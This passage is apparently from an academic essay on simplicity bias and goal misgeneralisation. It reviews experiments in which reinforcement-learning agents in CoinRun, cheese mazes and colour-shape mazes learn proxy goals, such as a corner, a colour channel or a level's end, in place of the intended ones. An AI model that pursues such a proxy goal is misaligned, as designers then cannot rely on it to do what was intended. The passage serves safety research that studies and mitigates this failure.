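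Ramasinghe and colleagues had noticed that networks that compute complicated functions before training also learn complicated functions better, and concluded that the starting function influences the result. *Neural Redshift* also reports a more direct test, in which training began from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones. The trained network did not keep a complex solution. In Woodward's terms, this is an intervention on the starting function that leaves the architecture unchanged, and it suggests that the architecture is a common cause of the complexity of the network's function before and after training.

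There are good reasons not to extend this conclusion to all training. Mingard and colleagues say that SGD can add useful biases of its own. It probably helps networks develop new internal features, which may explain why they outperform other methods on large datasets. The researchers think that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from biases introduced by the optimiser. They also recorded what each network had learned when it first fitted all its training data, but practical training often continues well past that point.

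In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label, using an activation function that made the more complex feature easier to learn. Early in training, the networks relied considerably on the more complex feature, but with enough further training they came to rely mainly on the simpler one. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so only the training process can explain the change.

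By Strevens's standard, leaving out the optimiser therefore seems a sound idealisation in explaining how complex the small networks' functions were when they first fitted their data. It would be wrong in explaining which features the image networks used, because that depended on when training stopped.

### What sets the strength of the bias

*Neural Redshift* also identifies the parts of a network that produce the bias. The researchers gave networks random weights and evaluated them on a grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of each resulting function by how much it consists of high-frequency waves, how far it requires high-order polynomials, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely, which makes it less likely that the findings depend on a convenient choice of measure.

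| Effect on the complexity of the functions | Features of the network |
|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU and similar activation functions, small weights, layer normalisation, residual connections |
| None | Width, size of the bias terms |
| Higher | Other activation functions such as tanh and sine, large weights, depth, multiplication of internal signals |

(Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size. Residual connections let a signal skip past a layer.)

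Width affects how much a network can represent but not how complex its functions tend to be, so we can leave it out of an explanation of the simplicity bias. ReLU networks kept this bias at every depth and weight size tested, while tanh and sine networks lost it as depth or weight size increased.

The researchers also had untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each generate a sequence of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The sequences were fairly simple and repetitive, and replacing the standard activation function with tanh or sine made them more complex. So language models seem to get the bias from the same components. But a language model has already had extensive training before people fine-tune it, and that training may matter far more than the bias of its random starting weights.

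### Which features the altered networks use

*Neural Redshift* tested whether the bias affects which of two features a network learns. It trained networks on images of a digit beside a band of colour. The correct output was a number proportional to both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so a network could do well by using either, and colour is the simpler one to use. It then tested the networks on images where only one feature still matched the answer.

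The researchers varied the bias by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. This has the same effect on the function as larger weights, but they say it avoids side effects on training. With a small constant, the networks relied on the colour. As the constant increased, their accuracy on the digit rose to a peak at an intermediate value, then fell. We should expect this if weakening the bias too far leads networks to learn functions more complex than either feature requires.

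In 2025, Teney and colleagues learned new activation functions from data. They represented an activation function as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with that function fixed, and an outer loop then moved the points to reduce the network's errors on data it had not trained on. Each round started with new random weights so that the function would work in newly initialized networks.

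They found that learned activation functions improved ordinary image classification little. A search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth version that is already popular. But ReLU did noticeably worse on several other kinds of task. When networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a category, a learned activation function raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1% on photographs of house numbers. Across 22 small arithmetic and algebra tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9%, and networks with activation functions learned for each task averaged 54.0%. On tasks like the house-number one, the networks that did better also computed more complex functions.

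The researchers tested shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that won't predict the label elsewhere, using images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, both halves of the image predicted the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. The researchers then trained one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph, and each made networks rely more on the intended half. Networks with the function favouring the photograph were still less accurate on photographs than networks trained on photographs alone, and with further training they drifted back to relying on the digit.

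This experiment is weaker evidence about simplicity than it first appears. The outer loop learned the function that favours the photograph from images in which only the photograph predicted the label. The activation function therefore carried information that distinguished the two features, even though the final training set didn't contain it. The authors also say that their method improves generalisation, which is different from adjusting simplicity. The experiment with colour bands is cleaner in this respect because the researchers changed a single constant.

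A stronger bias can sometimes help with unfamiliar data. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of much larger models that match images with text. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from unfamiliar settings, while those with a weaker bias were better at resisting adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image meant to fool the model.

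Chang and colleagues also measured which features the models responded to. In one CLIP model, strengthening the bias cut the response to fine detail from 2.06 to 1.33 on their scale but barely changed the response to broad, gradual patterns, which went from 3.28 to 3.22. The complexity measure that Teney and colleagues used in 2025, adapted to these models, showed almost no difference, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that the intervention had not changed the bias.

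### Feature choice as compression

All these experiments vary the strength of the bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead varied how complex and how predictive the features were, and how much data the networks received. They treat learning as a problem of sending the training labels to someone in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model p and then corrects its predictions, so the total cost is

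J(p) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The sum runs over the training examples, and p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the true label y for input x. A confident, correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total, but a confident mistake adds a lot.

With N examples, the expected cost is L(p) + N·D(p), plus a term that is the same for every model. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the model costs compared with the best possible predictions. A simple model that predicts less well is cheaper when N is small, and a complex model that predicts better is cheaper when N is large. They cost the same at

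N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

This has the same form as the small model's flip point without a head start, n = ΔK/b. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complex features, which works like a head start.

Their benchmark asks whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gives the right answer and its colour does so 75% of the time. Using colour then costs about 0.81 extra bits per example. Suppose, for illustration, that the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule:

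| Colour matches the label | Extra bits per example | Examples needed for the switch to shape | Examples among these where colour misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | about 1,230 | about 310 |
| 90% | 0.47 | about 2,130 | about 210 |
| 99% | 0.08 | about 12,400 | about 120 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough | none |

When the shortcut is more reliable, the switch requires more data in total but fewer exceptions to the shortcut. A model that relies on a colour cue that is right 99% of the time predicts more confidently, so each exception adds more to its loss. The small model wrongly treats every distinguishing episode as equally informative.

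To test the theory, Marty and colleagues had to measure L(p) for each feature. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data with all the other features shuffled, and added up the excess errors (in bits) until learning levelled off. A feature therefore counts as simple if networks learn it from few examples. The explanation isn't circular, because they measured simplicity in separate runs.

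They then trained small networks on the full images at many dataset sizes. To see which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually, probably because a network can rely partly on each feature.

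In another version, the digit's shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless because its meaning was reversed in half the images, but a pattern of pixels at the edge of each image showed whether it was reversed. A network that memorised 100 of these patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. Networks used shape when they had a moderate amount of data, and switched to colour and the memorised patterns when they had more. If the designers want the network to use shape, simplicity bias helps them here and extra data hurts. Simplicity bias therefore doesn't favour proxies as such, since a proxy can be the more complex option.

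Varying the number of patterns to memorise is also close to the clean test that Woodward's account calls for. Adding patterns makes the pattern rule more complex but no less accurate. The formula then predicts a later switch, and these runs were among those where the observed and predicted switch points agreed.

### Architecture as a difference-maker

For classifiers, these experiments support both earlier readings of "simplicity bias", as a variable and as a fixed relationship. Changing the weight scale or the activation function altered what networks learned. So did changing how simple the features were while keeping the kind of network the same.

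Architecture can also affect accuracy in ways that don't depend on simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues found that, on photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions could reach different accuracies at the same measured complexity. *Neural Redshift* likewise reports that some activation functions failed on complex tasks even after the researchers had tuned their complexity to suit those tasks. It is therefore safer to claim that the architecture made the difference than that its simplicity bias did, unless the researcher has measured the bias and ruled out the architecture's other effects.

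In ordinary training, the strength of the bias is probably more a potential difference-maker than an actual one, because ReLU-like activation functions, layer normalisation and residual connections are all standard and all push towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on such designs by trial and error, largely because they worked well on images. Still, Chang and colleagues found that one common type of CLIP model has a stronger bias than another.

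The compression formula weighs complexity against fit, and enough data can outweigh any fixed difference in complexity. This is the one-weight claim, and these results strengthen the evidence for it. None of them supports the claim that simplicity is the main determinant of what networks learn.

### From labels to goals

The case for extending this result to goals is plausible but incomplete. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a function from inputs to outputs. For an agent, that function is its policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. A goal with a short description may need a complicated policy, as "reach the exit" does in a maze. A bias towards simple policies therefore favours simple goals only where simple policies can achieve them. This is probably true in CoinRun, where an agent can go right without having to find the coin.

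An agent's training data also depend on its behaviour. A classifier is trained on the same images whatever it has learned so far, but an agent that has started to go right will mostly experience the results of going right. An early preference could therefore reinforce itself, which a prior over functions doesn't capture.

Some researchers have altered the bias in agents because the usual bias towards low frequencies may not suit reinforcement learning. Teney and colleagues mention Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), who gave agents inputs broken down into waves of different frequencies, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2024), who used sine activation functions. But an agent that earns more reward with a different bias might still pursue either of two goals that earn the same reward. To test whether the bias affects which goal an agent learns, a researcher could train CoinRun agents that differ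 only in the constant applied before each activation function. The coin would always be at the right-hand end during training, and the researcher would then move it.

Researchers could also apply the compression method to goals. With a separate measure of how easy each goal is to learn, they could predict how many distinguishing levels it would take to make agents seek the coin.

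## Training levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy

With enough data, classifiers can learn a feature despite its extra complexity. Researchers can test for the same effect in agents by adding levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy and measuring how many it takes for agents to learn the intended goal.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place instead of at the right-hand end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. They separately counted agents that died or got stuck.

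Even an agent that couldn't see the coin would sometimes run into it by accident. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than estimated for such an agent, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Both parts had trained on the same levels, so the levels alone can't explain why they learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, but the actor and critic also have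 different tasks, which might explain the different proxies.

In a second environment, the agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in randomly generated mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Mice trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

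A larger region makes many of the training mazes distinguish the cheese from the corner, yet the response is weaker than in CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had a large effect. This is probably because a randomly placed coin could be anywhere in the level, while the cheese was always near the corner. Heading for the corner was therefore still a good start in every maze. In the small model, this means there were many distinguishing episodes (a large n), but the proxy lost little fit in each one (a small b).

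Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with regions of size 1 to 10 and also found that larger ones helped. They then tried to correct the mice without changing the training mazes. Two-thirds of the way through training, they ran each mouse in mazes with cheese anywhere and asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo which of two paths was better. They built a new reward from its answers and used that reward for the rest of training. The mice generalised better at seven of the ten sizes, with the largest improvement at size 4.

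The new reward didn't help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. GPT-4 Turbo had compared paths in distinguishing mazes, so its answers contained information about the intended goal. But a mouse that goes to the corner behaves identically to one that goes to the cheese when the cheese is in the corner, so no reward for behaviour in those mazes can favour one over the other.

### Longer episodes, with fewer monsters

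In the shield example from Shah and colleagues, the agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. Collecting a shield earns no reward, but the shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. Agents therefore do best by collecting shields while monsters remain and then switching to apples.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters after step 25. The 25-step agent kept collecting shields when there were no monsters left to defend against, and it collected fewer apples than the 200-step agent. The 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

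Changing the episode length is not quite a clean intervention, because longer episodes also let an action affect rewards further in the future. But doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps changed almost nothing, which suggests that the time without monsters mattered more than the length itself. Keeping the episodes at 25 steps and starting some without monsters would test this more cleanly.

The agent in this example creates the distinguishing situations itself, by destroying the monsters. An agent can also create them too late. Shah and colleagues describe another agent that gets reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that chopping faster was always better. When it became competent, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions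 where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut down every tree and could never recover.

### How common do distinguishing levels have to be?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied this question with theorems and experiments. They define distinguishing levels in terms of return, the total reward from an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. The definition treats the two goals differently because it is meant to identify levels where training can penalise pursuit of the proxy.

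Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, where the objective is to maximise average return on a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and that training finds a policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within ε of the best pursues the proxy on every level. Its return matches the best possible on non-distinguishing levels and falls short by at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best.

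For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training gets within 2% of the best return, a mouse that ignores cheese could pass. If 90% of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing with C = 0.5, it will fall more than 0.45 short of the best average return. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they don't model inductive bias, which would help determine whether it does.

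The experiments used three environments in which a mouse moves around a 13 × 13 maze. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels, and the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy varied from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table gives the approximate share at which misgeneralisation stopped.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
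| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels they earned little intended reward but scored well on the proxy, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that a 2% share was enough to prevent misgeneralisation in CoinRun. That slightly overstates the earlier result, since Langosco and colleagues found that randomising placement in more levels helped further.

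Agents in the corner environment trained for 200 million steps in episodes of at most 128 steps, so each agent played at least 1.5 million episodes. When 1% of training was on levels meant to distinguish the goal from the proxy, the agent played more than 15,000 episodes on those levels and still learned the proxy. In the small model's first example, 8 distinguishing episodes were enough to cancel the proxy's advantage.

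One reason may be that an agent learns only from rewards it receives. A mouse that always heads for the corner rarely touches the cheese on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets little evidence that the cheese is worth reaching.

Training for longer also provides more distinguishing episodes. In the dish environment, with a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1,500 million steps weren't enough. This is roughly what we should expect if the number of distinguishing episodes matters, not just their share. A share of 0.01% over 1,500 million steps provides fewer distinguishing episodes than a share of 0.1% over 200 million steps, which was also too few.

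### Choosing levels by regret

A policy's regret on a level is the highest return any policy could get there minus the policy's own return. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse misses it. An algorithm that trains the mouse on high-regret levels will therefore select distinguishing levels as long as the mouse ignores the cheese, even if nobody has identified the proxy. Once the mouse learns to fetch the cheese in those levels, their regret falls and the algorithm moves on to others.

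The second theorem covers an ideal version of this method, called minimax regret, which selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels the algorithm could have chosen. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole level. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the minimum is zero, and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on every level. The guarantee is weaker when agents can't see the whole level.

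Selecting the levels with the lowest return would not work as well, since impossible levels also have low return. When the researchers tried this in the corner environment, about 80% of the levels the algorithm stored had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical methods. Robust prioritised level replay samples levels at random, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

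Both methods require a value for the best possible return on a level. The researchers used either the highest return an agent had achieved there so far or an exact calculation, which is possible only because the mazes are simple.

In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralisation when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, whereas random sampling needed about 10%. ACCEL with the exact calculation worked well in all three environments at every nonzero share, down to 0.001%. At a share of zero, neither method had any distinguishing levels to find, but ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralisation if its alterations were allowed to create them, for example by moving the cheese.

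The methods failed in some cases where, according to the theorem, an ideal method would succeed. In the keys environment, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate the best return from experience. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so agents seldom get a high return by chance, and the regret estimates were misleading. Both the theorem and the experiments also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, but designers may not have specified the right reward for situations they haven't thought of.

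### What made the difference?

The share of distinguishing levels is clearly a cause of the learned goal by Woodward's criterion. The random-sampling experiments come close to a clean intervention on that share, because distinguishing levels replaced ordinary ones while the network, the reward and the length of training stayed the same. Comparing random sampling with regret-based selection is less clean, because changing the selection method also changes which ordinary levels the agent sees. But the researchers tracked how often each method chose distinguishing levels, and in most cases the methods that prevented misgeneralisation had raised their share.

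The two theorems give different results under Strevens's procedure. The first theorem's premises are compatible with the agent learning the intended goal, so explaining why it learned the proxy requires a further premise about inductive bias or chance. The second theorem needs no such premise. If training found a policy close to minimax regret, good performance on the intended goal follows regardless of which goal was simpler, so Strevens would delete simplicity from the explanation. Simplicity could still help explain whether training found such a policy.

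The data alone don't show why one environment needed ten times the share of another. In the small model, the flip point is n = (ΔK − h)/b, so the threshold could be higher because the simplicity gap is larger, the proxy has a larger head start, or each distinguishing episode counts less against the proxy.

The last of these is a plausible explanation for keys and chests. An agent that collects too many keys still opens chests, only later. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of a chest by only about 2%, unless time runs out. In the corner and dish environments, an agent that pursues the proxy usually loses the whole reward.

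A simplicity gap may explain the difference between those two. The dish moves from level to level, so a mouse that pursues it already has to find an object in the maze and steer towards it. It could pursue the cheese with the same skill. The corner is always in the same place, so a mouse that pursues it may never learn to steer towards an object. The cheese goal would then require much more additional machinery in the corner environment than in the dish environment. This is a guess, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of any of these goals, and nobody else seems to have. Marty and colleagues' compression method could be used to measure it.

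Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closest to measuring a gap when they changed how the mouse sees the dish. The mouse's input is a stack of grids, called channels, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The cheese has one channel, while in the main experiments the dish had six identical ones, which the researchers say created "a slight inductive bias" towards the proxy. When the dish had only one channel, agents trained by random sampling were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding channels made them significantly more likely to misgeneralise.

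This is close to the clean test Woodward's theory requires, because the levels and rewards stayed the same and only the form of the input changed. It shows that inductive bias affects how many distinguishing levels an agent needs.

It is less clear whether the bias is towards simplicity. "Go to the dish" has the same wording however many channels there are. If a rule worked by naming a channel, six possible rules would pick out the dish and one the cheese, an advantage for the dish of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. But gradient descent may also learn faster from a signal that has six copies, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

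Agents trained with regret-based selection performed about equally well with one dish channel or several, because the algorithm kept finding distinguishing levels and training on them. The bias therefore made little difference to these agents, although it made a large difference when levels were chosen another way. The same pattern appears in the small model's population C, where simplicity affected the favoured goal only in runs without distinguishing episodes.

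### Does inductive bias only break ties?

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. They used about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose at some point between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the others, it often went to the corner and sometimes went to neither.

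The mouse was more likely to fetch the cheese when three distances were short: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision point to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision point to the cheese in steps. A statistical model based on these distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

The researchers also intervened inside the network, where eleven of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. In the examples they show, the mouse then acted as if the cheese had moved. It went to the new location if that was close to the corner and ignored it if it was far away. This gives better evidence than the statistics did that distance from the corner affects the choice, because the maze itself stayed the same.

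The result has prompted an argument against the view that training selects for reward first and uses inductive bias only to break ties. With a 5 × 5 region, the cheese is often not in the corner square, so going to the corner often earns nothing, while going to the cheese earns full reward. If reward came first, the mouse should have learned to go to the cheese wherever it was. Since it didn't, inductive bias must do more than break ties.

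The argument leaves out a third policy, heading for the top right and going to the cheese once it is close, which could also earn full reward in training. In a separate analysis of the same mouse, two of the researchers, writing as Peli and Alex, note that the decision point in a training maze is almost always inside the 5 × 5 region. The mouse therefore almost never had to choose between the corner and distant cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory report that their corrected mice earned the maximum training reward at every region size, including size 1, where they still generalised badly. So the 5 × 5 mouse may well have learned a policy that earned as much training reward as "go to the cheese", and the view that reward comes first could be true.

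But that defence creates a problem for the tie-break claim, which implies that if the two policies tied, the mouse learned the simpler one. The policy it learned, "head for the top right, then go to the cheese if it is close", takes longer to state than "go to the cheese". It might still be simpler for the network to carry out, because going towards one corner by default is easier than finding a path to cheese anywhere in a maze. Whether the tie-break claim holds could therefore depend on which measure of simplicity is used, and nobody has applied either measure to this mouse.

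The mouse may also have more than one goal. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several, each active in different situations. Peli and Alex think this is probably the better description, partly because straight-line distance to the cheese seems to matter even after they account for the number of steps. A mouse that simply valued distant rewards less would care only about steps. But their evidence for this effect is weak, because the effect disappeared in a second batch of 10,000 test runs. They also allow that a fairly simple single goal might fit, such as being near the corner with a bonus for reaching the cheese. If a learned goal is an outcome that the model reliably pursues, neither the cheese nor the corner qualifies. The small model can't represent this mouse, because it assumes that each run ends with one goal or the other.

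The experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are better evidence that inductive bias does more than break ties. Their test levels came from the same generator as the distinguishing levels in training, so in the corner environment with a 1% share, the agents did badly on a kind of level they had met thousands of times. There was no tie, because going to the cheese would have earned more reward in training. The difference was at most about 1% of the available return, and the agents learned the proxy anyway. At a share of about 10%, where following the proxy lost up to ten times as much reward, they learned the intended goal. A defender of the view that reward comes first could reply that the agents would have learned to go to the cheese with enough further training, as some did in the dish environment. But any real training run has to stop, and when it does, a bias can still outweigh a small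 advantage in reward, as the one-weight claim implies.

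## The same training repeated with different random seeds

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the proxy was a place or a direction. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze where the agent could not rely on location, because the goal object, a yellow diagonal line, appeared somewhere different in each level. After training, they replaced it with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. If the designers wanted an agent that collects lines, this is goal misgeneralisation.

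Simplicity bias seems to explain this result easily. The agent receives colour directly as numbers in its input but has to work out shape by comparing pixels, so colour is arguably the simpler feature. Langosco and colleagues also reported that the agent behaved consistently across several random seeds.

### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent can't choose the line when it is missing from the image, so the 89% may overstate the preference for colour.

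They therefore built a simpler version, with a 5 × 5 maze, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours. In most conditions they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object and random agents took 96, so they could tell an unusual preference from a loss of ability. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

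With the game's usual textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A general preference for colour over shape doesn't explain this, because neither line was yellow.

The agents' input does suggest an explanation. Each image has red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that relies on the green channel sees a green line as clearly as the yellow one it trained on, but it has trouble seeing a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem instead.

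Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents with black backgrounds, where a yellow line is visible only in the red and green channels. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Agents that more strongly preferred the green line to the red one also more strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line (regression R² = 0.56). The channel an agent used therefore accounts for about 56% of the variance in what had looked like a choice between colour and shape.

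The researchers conclude that the misgeneralisation comes mainly from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. But shape probably matters too. A red line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the red channel, so an agent that uses only this channel can tell them apart only by shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about both colour and shape.

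They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines used a single channel. Chance variation over 1,000 test levels can't produce a strong preference, though searching so many measurements is bound to turn up some oddities. If one seed in 512 gives a particular result, someone who trains 100 agents has an 18% chance of seeing it.

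### Do the channels tie in simplicity?

A defender of simplicity bias could reply that the red and green channels are equally simple, so the seed only breaks a tie between them. On this view, simplicity still explains why every agent picked a single channel instead of learning to recognise a yellow line.

The tie is plausible because, with black backgrounds, swapping red and green leaves the goal object unchanged. A rule that uses one channel should therefore be about as long as a rule that uses the other. The symmetry may not be perfect, since agents that preferred the red line lost some ability, unlike those that preferred the green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse may be responsible.

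However, not every agent picked a single channel. Many had no strong preference between the red and green lines, and had apparently learned to use both. If the reply were right, the split should also disappear when the training object uses only one channel, since there would be no tie to break. The researchers expected this too, and trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. When tested with a yellow line and a red gem, these agents still split roughly evenly. Both objects are fully visible in the red channel, so a choice of channel can't be the whole explanation. The researchers say they can't explain the result.

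The textured backgrounds better support a role for simplicity, in the sense of ease of learning. Their colours are unevenly distributed across the channels, so an object can stand out more in one channel than another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why the red and green lines had given such different results, and the results became much more alike with black backgrounds. The seed varied under both conditions, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The textured background probably made one channel easier to use without making a rule about that channel any shorter.

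Nobody seems to have measured how simple these features are for the agents. As with the two goals in CoinRun, a researcher could time how long separate groups of agents take to learn red lines and green lines, then use those times to predict how many agents trained on yellow lines will rely on each channel. She would need another measure for shape.

### One agent's goal and the spread across agents

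Among 100 agents trained in the same way, the seed is the actual difference-maker in Waters's sense, because nothing else varied. It explains why one agent prefers the green line and another the red. It doesn't explain why the group splits evenly, because a different set of 100 seeds would probably split in much the same way. The even split depends on what the runs share, including the two channels that reveal a yellow line.

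The small model shows why the seed's role doesn't count against simplicity. Suppose we know enough about each seed to include all its luck in the head start, h, so that the sign of L settles which goal the agent learns. There are no distinguishing episodes, so an agent learns the intended goal only if h is greater than ΔK. If h follows a bell curve centred on zero, the share of agents that learn the intended goal is:

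| Extra length of the intended goal (ΔK) | Standard deviation of h: 2 bits | Standard deviation of h: 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| 2 bits | 16% | 31% |
| 4 bits | 2% | 16% |
| 8 bits | 0.003% | 2% |

Within each cell, the seed accounts for all the variation, because ΔK, the gap in simplicity, is the same for every agent. But in most cells, ΔK explains why the intended goal is in the minority. An even split suggests that ΔK is small compared with the effect of the seed. Simplicity could still have an effect when ΔK is larger.

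The seed also explains a single agent's goal poorly, even though it meets Woodward's criterion for a cause. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and nearby seeds needn't give similar agents. If the seed fully determines which of two goals an agent learns, and half the seeds lead to each goal, its causal specificity is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. But nobody can use the seed to choose a goal without first training an agent to see which goal that seed produces.

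### Two factors behind one number

In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiment, the seed determined both the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on, so changing the seed doesn't intervene on either one alone. If a new seed produces an agent with a different goal, the new weights, the new levels or the combination could be responsible.

To separate the effects of the starting weights and the levels, a researcher would give each its own seed. She could train agents on all 100 combinations of 10 sets of starting weights and 10 sequences of levels. If either factor matters by itself, agents that share it will tend to use the same channel, even when the other factor differs. If agents that share only one factor show no such tendency, but each combination gives a repeatable result, the two factors interact. Agents also choose actions partly at random during training, so she should repeat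 each combination with several seeds for those choices. With five repeats, this would take about 330 hours of processor time in the simplified maze, compared with 20,000 in the original.

No one seems to have done this with the maze agents, but researchers have used similar designs with language models. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) tried every combination of a set of starting weights for the final layer and a set of data orders. The two factors had comparable effects on the models' performance.

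In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied which of two rules a network learns, a question closer to the one about goals. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. Every training string fitted both rules or neither. For each network design, they combined five sets of starting weights with three data orders. The two factors mattered about equally, and changing just one could shift accuracy by more than 90 percentage points on strings that fit only the counting rule.

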